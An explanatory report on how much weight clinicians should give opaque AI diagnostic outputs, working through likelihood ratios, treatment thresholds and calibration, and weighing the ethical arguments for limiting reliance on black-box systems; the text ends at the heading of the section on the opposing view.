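# How much weight should black-box diagnostic algorithms carry in treatment decisions? The arguments and the clinical evidence

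## What a black-box diagnostic system is and what it means to give it weight

A black-box diagnostic system is a computer program that takes in data about a patient and returns a finding, a probability or a recommendation by a process that its users, and often its makers, cannot follow. Hospitals use such systems to find tumours on scans, estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, and comment on proposed treatment plans. The programs use machine learning, which means they fit rules to large numbers of past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote.

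The weight of such an output is how much it should change what a clinician believes about the patient and what she does next. Some writers hold that opacity itself limits this weight, while others hold that the weight should depend only on how often the system is right. Both groups rely on the same few measures, and understanding the arithmetic behind them makes it easier to see where much of the disagreement lies.

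### What the systems take in and give out

Black-box diagnostic systems are a type of clinical decision support software. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) adopts an older division of this software into three groups: programs that retrieve documents relevant to the case, programs that issue alerts or recommendations for a particular patient, and displays, such as dashboards, that arrange information so that a clinician can see the problem. Black-box systems mostly belong to the second group.

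Image-reading systems take in a scan, a photograph or a digitised tissue slide and return a label, a marked region or a number. The system that pathologists used in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) finds the cells in a patch of stained tissue, sorts them into tumour and non-tumour, and returns the percentage of tumour cells. This percentage affects treatment indirectly. A laboratory uses it to judge whether a sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test (direct sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells), and the test result guides the choice of drug. If the system overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour in it and miss a mutation, which can lead a doctor who may never have seen the slide to choose the wrong drug.

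Risk scores take in many facts about one patient and return a probability. The October 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists health records, laboratory results, features drawn from images and physiological signals among the inputs, and deterioration, complications, recurrence, hospital admission and death among the outcomes. ADNEX, a well-studied risk score, is used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX to explain performance measures. ADNEX is a conventional regression model, not a black box, but the same measures apply unchanged to opaque systems. A surgeon at a cancer centre can use the ADNEX probability to choose between conservative and advanced surgery, while a gynaecologist elsewhere can use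 it to decide whether to refer the patient.

An alert is a message that interrupts a clinician when a risk score passes a set value. The program runs in the background without anyone requesting it, and the alert may appear at any point in a hospital stay, even long after the first diagnosis. In heart medicine, according to *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (March 2026), AI outputs often serve either as risk predictions for a clinician to interpret or as triggers for further tests and treatment.

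Language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in text, are usually consulted last, after the clinician has formed a view. The record system sends the model the notes and the clinician's draft plan, and the model returns comments, such as that a test is missing, two drugs interact, or another diagnosis should be considered. The comments rarely come with a probability, so their error rate is harder to state than that of a program that marks scans as positive or negative.

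A clinician using any of these systems needs to know what its output refers to, which can be unclear. Pierce and colleagues cite a review of algorithms that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The review found 44 different definitions of the condition. Most of the models were described as following one widely accepted international definition, yet most left out its criterion on urine output, the part with the most prognostic value. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, an estimated or an ideal weight. A physician who sees "high risk of acute kidney injury" may therefore be reading a prediction about a different condition from the one she would treat. Seeing how the algorithm works would not help her if the definition of the condition stayed vague.

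### Three sources of opacity

Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, give three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its output. The company may keep the algorithm a trade secret. Its users may lack the training to understand it. Or it may be too complex for anyone to follow, including the people who built it.

Different kinds of opacity have different remedies. If a company sells a score that adds up eight weighted facts about the patient but keeps the weights secret, a regulator could end the opacity simply by making the company publish them. If the weights are public but the ward staff have never learned to read a regression formula, a training course would be enough. Zhang and Zhang therefore think that regulation and education can reduce trade secrecy and lack of expertise. They keep the term "black box" for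 complexity, where the inputs and outputs are visible and understandable but the process between them is not.

Disclosing a system's design does little to reduce opacity that comes from complexity. Rosbach and colleagues published the design of their cell detector down to the number of filters in each layer and the learning rate, and the system displays the cells it has detected so that a pathologist can check the count. The pathologist still cannot tell from this why the network classified a particular cell as a tumour cell. That classification depends on a very large set of fitted numbers, none of which has a medical meaning by itself. Zhang and Zhang add that even a complete mathematical account would be hard to turn into a medical one, because the network uses statistical correlations and a medical explanation has to identify causes.

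Some algorithms are interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to see how each input affects the output. The eight-item score would become one if the company published its weights. For opaque systems, developers often supply a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output produced afterward, such as a heat map laid over the scan. This explanation may not match how the system produced the output.

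Arguments about opacity go wrong when they shift from one source of opacity to another. The argument that a hospital should refuse a secret algorithm is an argument for disclosure, so it doesn't apply to a deep network whose parameters are all published. The philosophical dispute about how much weight to give these systems mainly concerns the opacity that remains when nothing is secret and everyone is competent.

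### From an output to a probability

Two figures describe the performance of a system with a yes-or-no output. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. If the system computes a score, someone must choose the cut-off above which the result counts as positive, and McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) noted that physicians can set it to suit their purpose. A lower cut-off flags more patients who have the disease, but also more who don't.

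Overall accuracy, the share of all outputs that are correct, is a poor substitute for the pair. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (September 2026) points out that when a condition is rare, a model that puts every patient in the larger class will have high accuracy but no clinical value. If one patient in ten has the disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 90% of the time.

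The likelihood ratio combines sensitivity and specificity into the quantity that a clinician needs. It is the probability of a given result in a patient with the disease, divided by the probability of the same result in a patient without it. For a positive result this comes to

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity).

*Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) shows eye doctors how to apply Bayes' rule using a likelihood ratio. The clinician converts her prior probability (her estimate before the test) into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back into a probability. By the paper's rule of thumb, a ratio above 10 is large and often conclusive, one from 5 to 10 is moderate, and one between 1 and 2 barely matters.

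In a hypothetical case, a woman comes to a clinic with a persistent cough. One in ten patients like her has a certain lung infection, so her prior odds are 1 to 9. A black-box system analyzes her chest image and returns "positive". Its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

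Of a thousand such patients, 100 have the infection, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 who don't have it. Only half of the 180 flagged patients are therefore ill, even though the system is working properly. Many people expect a figure near 90%. The same thing happens with real instruments. In an example from Parikh and colleagues, a strongly positive glaucoma scan with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises a middle-aged patient's probability of having glaucoma from 2.5% to only about 38%.

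### From a probability to a treatment

Whether 50% is enough to start treatment depends on what treatment does to people with and without the disease. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving her untreated, and H the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the treatment threshold:

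p* = H / (H + B).

Above the threshold p*, treating does more good than harm on average. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived this rule in 1975, according to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). Doctors routinely apply something like it without doing the algebra. *How do physicians decide to treat*, a 2014 paper, gives the example of a physician who prescribes an antibiotic for a sore throat once a streptococcal infection seems likely enough for the benefits to outweigh the harms.

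If the benefit in the cough case is four times the harm, the treatment threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%, so the clinician should treat at a 50% probability of disease. For every hundred flagged patients treated, fifty gain four units each and fifty lose one unit each, a net gain of 150 units.

At another hospital, the same system might have a sensitivity of only 60% and a specificity of 70%. Parikh and colleagues note that sensitivity falls when patients come early in the disease, and Zhang and Zhang that a system may do worse on data unlike those used to train it. The system still displays "positive", but the likelihood ratio is now 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. This is below the threshold, so the clinician should not treat on this evidence; treating a hundred such patients would do slightly more harm than good.

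The threshold is a matter of judgement, and people disagree about it. For ADNEX, a common recommendation is advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is 10% or higher, which treats the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour as nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians in different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable. The choice of threshold can also change which algorithm is better. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (September 2026) compared programs that screen for opioid misuse. At thresholds below about 18%, a program that caught more true cases performed better despite its false alarms, while a more balanced program performed better at higher thresholds.

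The threshold for treatment also depends on how bad each patient considers the possible outcomes. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider whether someone who has had a blood clot should stay on the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. The disease is already certain here, so the threshold applies to the risk of recurrence. In the trial they use, the drug cut recurrences by 81% and raised the risk of major bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, treatment is worthwhile once the risk of recurrence exceeds 0.048 / 0.812, or 5.9%. Most patients, though, regard a bleed as about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%, and for those who most fear clots it falls to 0.3%. So a risk score of 3%, however accurate, would be a reason to stop the drug for one patient and to continue it for another.

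The model has never become common in bedside practice, and Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that physicians often act above or below the threshold it sets. This report uses the model as a standard for what an output would have to achieve to justify a treatment.

### When an output cannot change the decision

Pauker and Kassirer extended the idea in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) to the question of whether to test. The physician should neither test nor treat if the probability of disease is below a lower "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing if it is above an upper "test-treatment" threshold. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, because only there can the result change her decision.

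In the cough case, the weight the output deserves depends heavily on the system's performance. If the imaging itself carries no risk, a system with 90% sensitivity and specificity can change the decision for any patient whose prior probability is between roughly 3% and 69%. With the second hospital's weaker figures, the range shrinks to between 11% and 30%. Our patient's prior probability is 10%, just below that range. In the second hospital, neither a positive nor a negative result should change her treatment on its own, so the output should carry no weight in that decision.

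These ranges treat the system as a device with two possible results. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan argues that many tests instead return a continuous score, and that the best cut-off for that score depends on the prior probability. Clinicians who ignore this, he argues, test too rarely. This is directly relevant to AI systems, many of which compute a score but show the user only "positive" or "negative".

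When the system shows a probability, clinicians can compare it directly with the threshold, and calibration becomes the property that matters. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (August 2026) gives the example of heart surgery, where about 10% of the patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk of death do die. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is the ability to give sick patients higher probabilities than healthy ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a validation on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. Yet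 every woman would then fall far below the 10% threshold, and nobody would get advanced surgery.

Calibration comes in degrees. A model's average prediction can match the average risk on a ward even if it predicts 5% for half the patients and 15% for the other half when the true risk in both halves is 10%. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (September 2026) ties the guarantee of non-harmful decisions to a stricter level of calibration, where the event rate among patients with a given predicted risk equals that risk. Developers seldom check calibration. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review of October 2026, found that only 12 of 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease had assessed it. For the other 157, a clinician has no published basis for comparing the predicted probability with a treatment threshold, however well the model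 ranks patients.

### Independent evidence and repeated evidence

The clinician in the first hospital now examines her patient and finds a physical sign with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the sign is independent of the system's output, she can multiply the odds again. Odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, which raises the probability of infection from 50% to 80%. Independence here means that among patients with the infection, those with and without the sign are equally likely to get a positive output, and that the same is true among patients without the infection.

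Suppose that instead of examining the patient she runs a second program on the same chest image, also with 90% sensitivity and specificity. The two programs' errors are unlikely to be independent, because an old scar that misled one will probably mislead the other. If they were independent, two positive results would give odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability of illness. But say that each program flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, with 70 flagged by both, and that both programs flag 86 of the 100 sick patients. Then 156 patients have two positive results and 86 of them are ill, so the probability is 55%. The second program has raised it by five percentage points, compared with thirty for the physical sign. A radiologist's reading of the same image also adds less to the extent that the same features mislead her.

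This kind of overlap is easy to miss. Parikh and colleagues diagnose glaucoma from raised eye pressure (likelihood ratio 6.25), a damaged optic disc (20) and a positive scan of the nerve fibre layer (20). Applying all three ratios raises the probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to 98.7%. But the disc and nerve fibre layer findings both reflect damage to the same nerve, so the true figure is probably lower. An opaque system makes the problem worse, because the clinician may not know which of her own findings it has already used. If a risk score already includes the patient's fever and she adjusts the score upwards for it, she counts the fever twice.

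### Measuring the weight that people give

So far the weight has been the one that an output deserves. Psychologists have a measure for the weight that people actually give, the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues trace to Harvey and Fischer (1997):

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A doctor puts the probability of disease at 20%, sees the system's estimate of 80%, and settles on 50%. She has moved 30 of the 60 points between her own estimate and the system's, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, exceeds 1 if she overshoots it, and is undefined if her first estimate and the advice are the same.

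People generally move about 30% of the way towards advice, a weight of about 0.3, according to Soll and Larrick (2009), cited by Rosbach and colleagues. The weight tends to be higher for algorithms. Pálfi and colleagues (2022) found a weight of about 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI system. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour percentages on 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the system's estimate in view. The average weight was 0.51 overall, 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 under a ten-second countdown.

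The value of 0.51 can include changes other than movement toward the AI's advice. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the formula that ignores the direction of the movement, so a pathologist who moves away from the advice still scores above zero. The variant also counts ordinary variation as reliance, since two readings by the same person two weeks apart will differ somewhat even without advice. The study had no group that judged the images twice without AI to measure this variation. These problems affect the comparison between hurried and unhurried readings less than they affect the absolute figure.

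A more basic limitation is that the weight of advice measures how far a person's estimate moved, not whether the move was right. Researchers sometimes treat 0.5 as the rational value for well-meant advice that is independent of one's own estimate. That makes sense when two equally good judges estimate the same quantity, such as a percentage of cells, because the average of their estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. Diagnosis often works differently. Suppose the clinician in the cough case first finds the physical sign, which raises her estimate from 10% to 31%. The system, using the image and the same 10% prior, returns 50%. Bayes' rule puts the combined probability at 80%, higher than either figure, because each rests on evidence that the other lacks. Her weight of advice would then be about 2.6, but many researchers clip values to the range from 0 to 1, and they would record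 her correct reasoning as complete deference to the system. If both figures came from the same image, a weight well below 1 could be correct.

An output can also change a doctor's estimate without changing the treatment. If the doctor treats patients whose probability of disease is above 20%, an output that raises a patient's probability from 60% to 90% doesn't affect the decision, but a rise from 18% to 22% leads the doctor to treat. Experiments that record only estimates can miss this difference, and so can a rule that limits how much an output may influence estimates.

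### Ways to limit the weight

Proposals to restrict the influence of opaque systems fall into a few types. The example of the patient with a 50% probability and a 20% threshold shows what each type would do.

- No treatment on the output alone. The clinician may use the output to order tests, to watch the patient more closely or to look again, but she needs some other ground for treating. Our patient would have to wait, although the expected benefit already favours treatment. This asks for more than a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must review the output before anything happens, since a reviewer can simply agree, and people do sometimes accept wrong advice from a machine.
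- Independent confirmation. Treatment requires a second piece of evidence that does not come from the same data, such as the physical sign. If the sign is present, the probability is 80% and the rule costs only the time of the examination. If it is absent, and its absence halves the odds, the probability is still 33%. The rule then forbids a treatment that the threshold supports.
- A required explanation. The output counts only if it comes with reasons that a clinician can assess. Read strictly, this excludes black boxes however accurate they are; read loosely, a heat map will satisfy it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (September 2026) sets out a middle version for systems that rank heart-rhythm drugs: they should supply the factors behind each drug's ranking, the alternatives, the uncertainty and the reasons for any abstention,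 and certain results should go to a clinician for review.
- Use only where validated. The output has weight in hospitals and patient groups for which somebody has measured its performance, and none elsewhere. This would have protected the patients of the second hospital, where the likelihood ratio was 2 and not 9. It places no restriction on opacity as such.
- No limit beyond measured performance. The clinician multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, compares the result with the threshold and acts. She treats at 50% and holds back at 18%, and whether anyone can follow the path from image to output plays no part, provided that the ratio is correct for the patient in front of her and that she has not counted the same evidence twice.

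## The case for limiting reliance because the system is opaque

Some philosophers and doctors think the clinician in the cough case should hesitate to act on an output that nobody can explain, even if the system is accurate. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) identified how much weight to give machine advice in medical decisions as one of two questions that deserve more attention from philosophers and bioethicists.

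A hospital can learn how often an opaque system errs, and whether it errs more for some groups of patients, by comparing a large set of its outputs with what turned out to be true. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, concede this although they favour transparent systems. The most familiar argument for caution, that nobody can rely on a system without seeing how it works, is therefore also the weakest. The better arguments are that something is still missing even when the system is accurate.

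### A doctor who cannot explain her decision

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, starts from the American Medical Association's code of ethics, under which physicians owe their patients care that is effective and respects their dignity and autonomy. Chan argues that such care requires the physician to be able to explain the diagnosis and the recommended treatment. A physician who takes either from a black box cannot explain it, and the machine cannot explain it for her. Chan concludes that even if the output is reliable, she should avoid "straightforward" use of such systems, which means acting on an output without understanding the reasons for it.

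The premise that good care requires explanation needs defending, and Chan defends it by describing how explanations help patients. Some patients refuse to believe bad news because they lack information, and a doctor who can show how she reached the diagnosis may persuade them to accept treatment. Others want answers as a sign that the doctor takes them seriously. A patient choosing between treatments needs a doctor who knows why one of them suits that patient better. Side effects also tempt patients to stop treatment, and Chan cites DiMatteo and colleagues (1993) for evidence that patients are more likely to keep to it if the doctor has answered all their questions.

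Chan allows two exceptions. A physician may use the system as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker. She forms her own view, the system suggests something she missed, and she confirms the suggestion from her experience, clinical studies or other facts about the patient. She may also use it for a patient in a dire condition, who has little to lose from an unexplained decision, provided the patient consents and the case meets conditions like those for experimental therapies.

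In the cough case, the co-pilot exception in effect requires independent confirmation, so the clinician should not treat a patient without the physical sign, even at a 33% probability of infection. For every hundred such patients, withholding treatment denies 33 of them four units of benefit each and spares the other 67 one unit of harm each, a net loss of 65 units. Chan acknowledges a trade-off between explainable care and the power of AI, and this loss shows its size in one invented case.

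Critics often reply that doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without knowing why they work. A more damaging reply is that doctors can still explain what patients probably want to know. A woman told she has a lung infection will probably ask what it is, how sure the doctor is, what the treatment does and what happens if she waits. The doctor can answer all of these questions from knowledge of the disease and the system's error rates. The doctor can't say which features of the image produced the result, but a study from 1993 can't show that patients abandon treatment for that reason.

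Opacity is a stronger reason to limit reliance on algorithms for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. According to *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2022), doctors who make decisions together with patients must understand why the patient's condition calls for an intervention, have grounds to trust the evidence and reasoning behind it, know its benefits and harms, and explain all this clearly. An opaque diagnosis mainly makes the reasoning harder to trust, while an opaque recommendation can also leave the doctor unsure why the treatment suits the patient.

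Chan's own advice on disagreement weakens the ban further. If the doctor and the system still disagree after the doctor has consulted a colleague, the doctor may follow her own judgement. But Chan also thinks it reasonable for the doctor to tell the patient about the disagreement, explain that the system is opaque, and let the patient decide. If an informed patient may choose the opaque recommendation over the doctor's, it is hard to see why the patient may not choose it when the doctor has no firm view. Read literally, the argument gives an unconfirmed output no weight outside desperate cases. Given the replies, it supports something closer to a duty to tell the patient that a system contributed, how often it is right, and that nobody can fully explain its output.

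### What doctors can learn from a transparent system

Lim and colleagues focus more on how opacity affects the doctor. They call a system transparent if a practitioner can, in practice, find out everything about how it works that matters to her decision. This includes interpretable models and black boxes with a post-hoc explanation that closely matches how the system produced its output.

In Lim and colleagues' main example, a doctor favours one treatment and the system recommends another. She finds that the patient's ethnicity contributed to the recommendation, investigates why, and learns of a genetic disposition she had overlooked. She changes her plan, and what she has learned will help her with later patients. Had the link been spurious, she could have spotted that and kept to her plan. Lim and colleagues call this process critical engagement, and they argue that it makes doctors better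 at their work, which benefits patients.

With an opaque system, the same disagreement leaves the doctor with two bad options. If the system is more accurate than doctors, keeping to her own plan is worse for patients on average. If she follows the system, she acts against her own judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, and Lim and colleagues think she loses some of her integrity by doing so.

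One objection is that explanations may be useless, as when a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy partly because the patient plays badminton. Lim and colleagues reply that the hobby may be a proxy for an active life and could start a useful conversation, and that better design and training would make explanations easier to use. Another objection is that a second program could supply plausible reasons for the output, regardless of how the system reached it. Lim and colleagues compare such a program to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions, and say patients would be right to ignore him.

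An explanation helps the patient at hand only if the doctor can use it to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a system picks the better of two treatments in 95 of 100 cases. A doctor who rejects ten of its recommendations and catches three of the five errors also rejects seven correct ones, so her patients get the better treatment in only 91 cases. More than half of her rejections have to be right for her to do better than she would by accepting every recommendation.

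Transparency also bears more directly on weight, because it can show a clinician whether a risk score already includes one of her own findings, so that she doesn't count it twice. A list of the inputs is enough to show this when the finding is an entry on a form, but not when the input is an image or a page of notes, because the list doesn't show which details affected the result.

Lim and colleagues claim only that hospitals have a reason to prefer transparent systems, and that hospitals must weigh this reason against any loss of accuracy. They expect it to count for less in emergencies, when nobody has time to study an explanation. Their argument sets no limit on how much weight an opaque system's output should carry. In the dilemma they describe, following the more accurate system still gives the patient the better chance.

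### Accuracy that never reaches the patient

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence*, base their case on the point that an accurate output helps only if someone acts on it. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and Hatherley and colleagues report that this happens most when users are experts, have seen the system make a mistake, or find it opaque. A less accurate system that clinicians understand may therefore help patients more than a more accurate one that they ignore.

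An interpretable model could lead to more correct decisions than a more accurate black box if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases, and are as likely to follow a model when it is wrong as when it is right. If a black box is right in 95% of cases and they follow it half the time, they will be right in 87.5% of cases. If an interpretable model is right in 90% of cases and they follow it 90% of the time, they will be right in 89%.

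The philosopher Alex John London called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because the lost accuracy harms patients. Hatherley and colleagues apply the same phrase to a blanket preference for accuracy. They also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of deep networks on structured data with naturally meaningful features, a kind of data common in medicine.

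The obvious reply is to train doctors to follow the black box more often. If they followed it in two thirds of cases instead of half, they would be right 90% of the time and it would be the better purchase. Hatherley and colleagues answer that developers have to design for the clinicians who will use the system, even if those clinicians' preference is a prejudice. That is a fair point about design, but it gives an individual doctor no reason to discount an accurate black box. In the example, she would be right most often if she followed it every time.

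If sound, the argument supports preferring interpretable models wherever clinicians' reactions cancel out the accuracy advantage of opaque ones. But it depends on how clinicians respond to each kind of model. They might trust a readable model too much, and the same reasoning would then favour the black box. Hatherley and colleagues do not call opaque systems unacceptable, and they allow that the risks may eventually fall far enough to justify using them.

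### Value choices inside a ranking

A system that ranks treatments has to compare outcomes of different kinds, such as a longer life and a more comfortable one. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. If such a program contains fixed value judgements that neither doctor nor patient can see, the patient gets advice based on somebody else's priorities. McDougall warns that this could return medicine to paternalism. In the blood clot example, a program that displayed only "stop" at a 3% risk of recurrence would fail the patients who most fear clots, even if its risk estimate were perfect.

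Measuring a system's accuracy doesn't remove this problem. *Owning Decisions* (2024) points out that a system can get all the facts right and still evaluate them differently from the person using it. Test data record what happened to patients but seldom what they cared about.

Even if a system's objective is published, a doctor may be unable to judge its recommendations. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient, Alice, who wants to live long enough to see her granddaughter born. Her doctor, Bob, thinks that chemotherapy fits this wish. A system that maximises years of life could still recommend palliative care, for instance if it estimates that chemotherapy would not give her enough time. Bob knows the objective, but he can't tell whether the recommendation reflects a fact about Alice's prognosis or a mistake.

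Designers can avoid much of the difficulty by having the system predict outcomes and letting people rank them. The system would show the chance of survival and of each serious side effect under each treatment, and the doctor and patient would weigh them. How the system calculates those probabilities could stay opaque without hiding a ranking of outcomes, although someone would still have to choose which outcomes to predict. McDougall similarly calls for a "value-flexible" system that responds to each patient's goals. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, an exploratory pilot of July 2026, tried a version of this for choosing antidepressants. Doctors preferred to decide for themselves how much each side effect mattered rather than have experts decide. The finding concerns only doctors' preferences, and a doctor's priorities, like an expert's, may differ from the patient's.

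If McDougall is right, clinicians should not choose a treatment by its ranking until the ranking reflects the patient's priorities, and developers should disclose the priorities they built in. Switching to an interpretable model would not be enough, because a readable formula can also contain the wrong priorities. The objection mostly does not apply to diagnostic outputs, although whoever sets the cut-off for "positive" still decides how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed case.

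Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, describe a conflict that would arise even if the system had no hidden values. They assume that AI systems will come to outperform doctors. A doctor will then have a duty, other things being equal, to follow the system, just as a general practitioner defers to a specialist who reads a scan. But patient-centred medicine requires doctor and patient to share information and deliberate together, and neither has access to the grounds for the system's output. Bjerring and Busch don't resolve the conflict. Medicine could restrict itself to transparent systems, hope for better explanations, or relax its ideals. A defender of black boxes can answer that doctor and patient mostly deliberate about goals and acceptable risks, which they can do with only a probability. Bjerring and Busch identify a drawback of deferring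 to the system but don't show that it outweighs the gain in accuracy.

### When there is not enough for everyone

For about two decades, most countries have given donor livers first to the patients most likely to die while waiting, using a score based on three blood measurements. The United Kingdom moved to a formula that uses 28 facts about the donor and recipient, and people can still assess their relative weights. Neural networks may better predict which patient will benefit most from a given liver, but they do not show how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

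*"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to argue that justice requires more than good results. A fair procedure lets people see the grounds for a decision, check them for bias and hold someone responsible. An opaque score makes all three harder. Even if the developers leave out ethnicity, occupation and place of residence, a combination of clinical variables may act as a proxy for them. A patient who drops down the waiting list, and may die as a result, cannot find out whether this happened in her case. Rueda and colleagues conclude that procedural fairness requires explainability, even where an opaque system would make better use of the organs.

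Rueda and colleagues acknowledge that patients also have a complaint if they lose out because a cruder formula gave the liver to someone else. The public seems to give that complaint more weight. In a study they cite, by Nussberger and colleagues (2022), people tended to give up interpretability for accuracy when the two conflicted in the allocation of scarce treatments. Most members of two citizens' juries also chose accuracy over interpretability for kidney transplants. A hospital can also look for bias without seeing how the system works internally, by comparing how it treats different groups, though the hospital can't tell from unequal results alone whether an improper factor caused them.

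Rueda and colleagues give practical advice that is milder than their conclusion. They accept that accuracy may come first if three livers are available for three compatible patients, because nobody goes without. When someone will go without, they want people to make the final decision and the hospital to explain why it adopted the system, what precautions the developers took against bias and which ethical criteria guide the allocation. Their advice amounts to a duty to explain the institution's policy and a preference for interpretable models in true rationing. It has little bearing on the woman with the cough, because her treatment takes nothing from anyone else.

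### Explaining harm afterwards

After a serious safety incident, healthcare providers in the UK have a duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients openly what happened. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* that opaque systems can leave clinicians unable to do this properly. In their hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department lethargic and mildly confused. An AI triage system rates her as low risk for sepsis, staff prioritise other patients, and several hours later she goes into septic shock. Her beta-blockers had held down her heart rate, a measure that counted heavily in the system's estimate. Investigators cannot establish why her confusion counted for so little, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

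Ibrahim and Hudson argue that clinicians owe patients an account of harm, so there should be a presumption against using opaque systems in high-risk settings when the systems foreseeably prevent that account. They don't fault doctors for often not knowing why something went wrong. But an investigator can question a doctor about her reasoning, while the design of an opaque system rules out a comparable inquiry.

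In Ibrahim and Hudson's own case, the hospital could still tell the woman that the system rated her as low risk, that staff relied on the rating, and that her medication had masked a warning sign. Some of what it could not tell her was a trade secret, but it could have negotiated access before buying the system. Ibrahim and Hudson want an explanation to include the main features behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the system's error rates for similar patients. Testing can measure those error rates without access to the model's inner workings. A test on patients taking beta-blockers might have exposed the weakness before the system harmed anyone. But a doctor who knew how heavily the system weighted heart rate would be more likely to think of running that test.

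The woman was harmed because staff accepted a reassuring output. A rule against treating on the output alone would not have helped her, so any cap on the output's weight would also have to cover decisions to wait. Ibrahim and Hudson would instead make audit trails and intelligible explanations a condition of buying high-risk systems, and would accept opacity in low-risk ones, such as a program that predicts missed appointments. Their argument supports a duty to disclose and a strong preference for systems that staff can explain, but not a fixed limit on how far an output may move a clinician's estimate.

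### What would count against these arguments

The arguments grant that the system is accurate, so better accuracy figures would not refute most of them. Hatherley and colleagues' argument is the most open to refutation by evidence. It would fail in any setting where a trial showed that patients did better when ordinary clinicians used the opaque system than when they used an interpretable one.

Lim and colleagues also claim that doctors who can examine a system's workings judge better and gain skill. They cite an experiment in which explanations did not help clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) as a reason for better design and training, which makes their claim harder to test. A fair test would need faithful explanations and doctors trained to use them. If those doctors did no better than doctors with a black box, most of the argument would fail.

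Part of Chan's argument can also be tested. If patients who knew that their diagnosis came from a black box accepted it and kept to their treatment as well as other patients did, effective care would not require an explanation. The claims about dignity and autonomy are harder to test, because a doctor might owe patients reasons even if they don't miss them. Rueda and colleagues similarly want hospitals to monitor public opinion but don't think a majority can settle an ethical dispute. McDougall's objection would not apply to a system whose recommendations changed with the patient's priorities. Ibrahim and Hudson present no data of their own and call for studies of what patients expect to hear about AI after an error. If harmed patients found an honest account sufficient without the algorithm's reasons, the presumption against opaque systems would lose much of its support.

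## The case for letting measured accuracy set the weight

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge an opaque system by how well it performs in tests, even if no one can explain its outputs. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and credit London's essay with founding one of the two main camps. On London's view, the clinician in the cough case may act on a positive scan without knowing the reasons behind it.

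### Medicine often works without mechanisms

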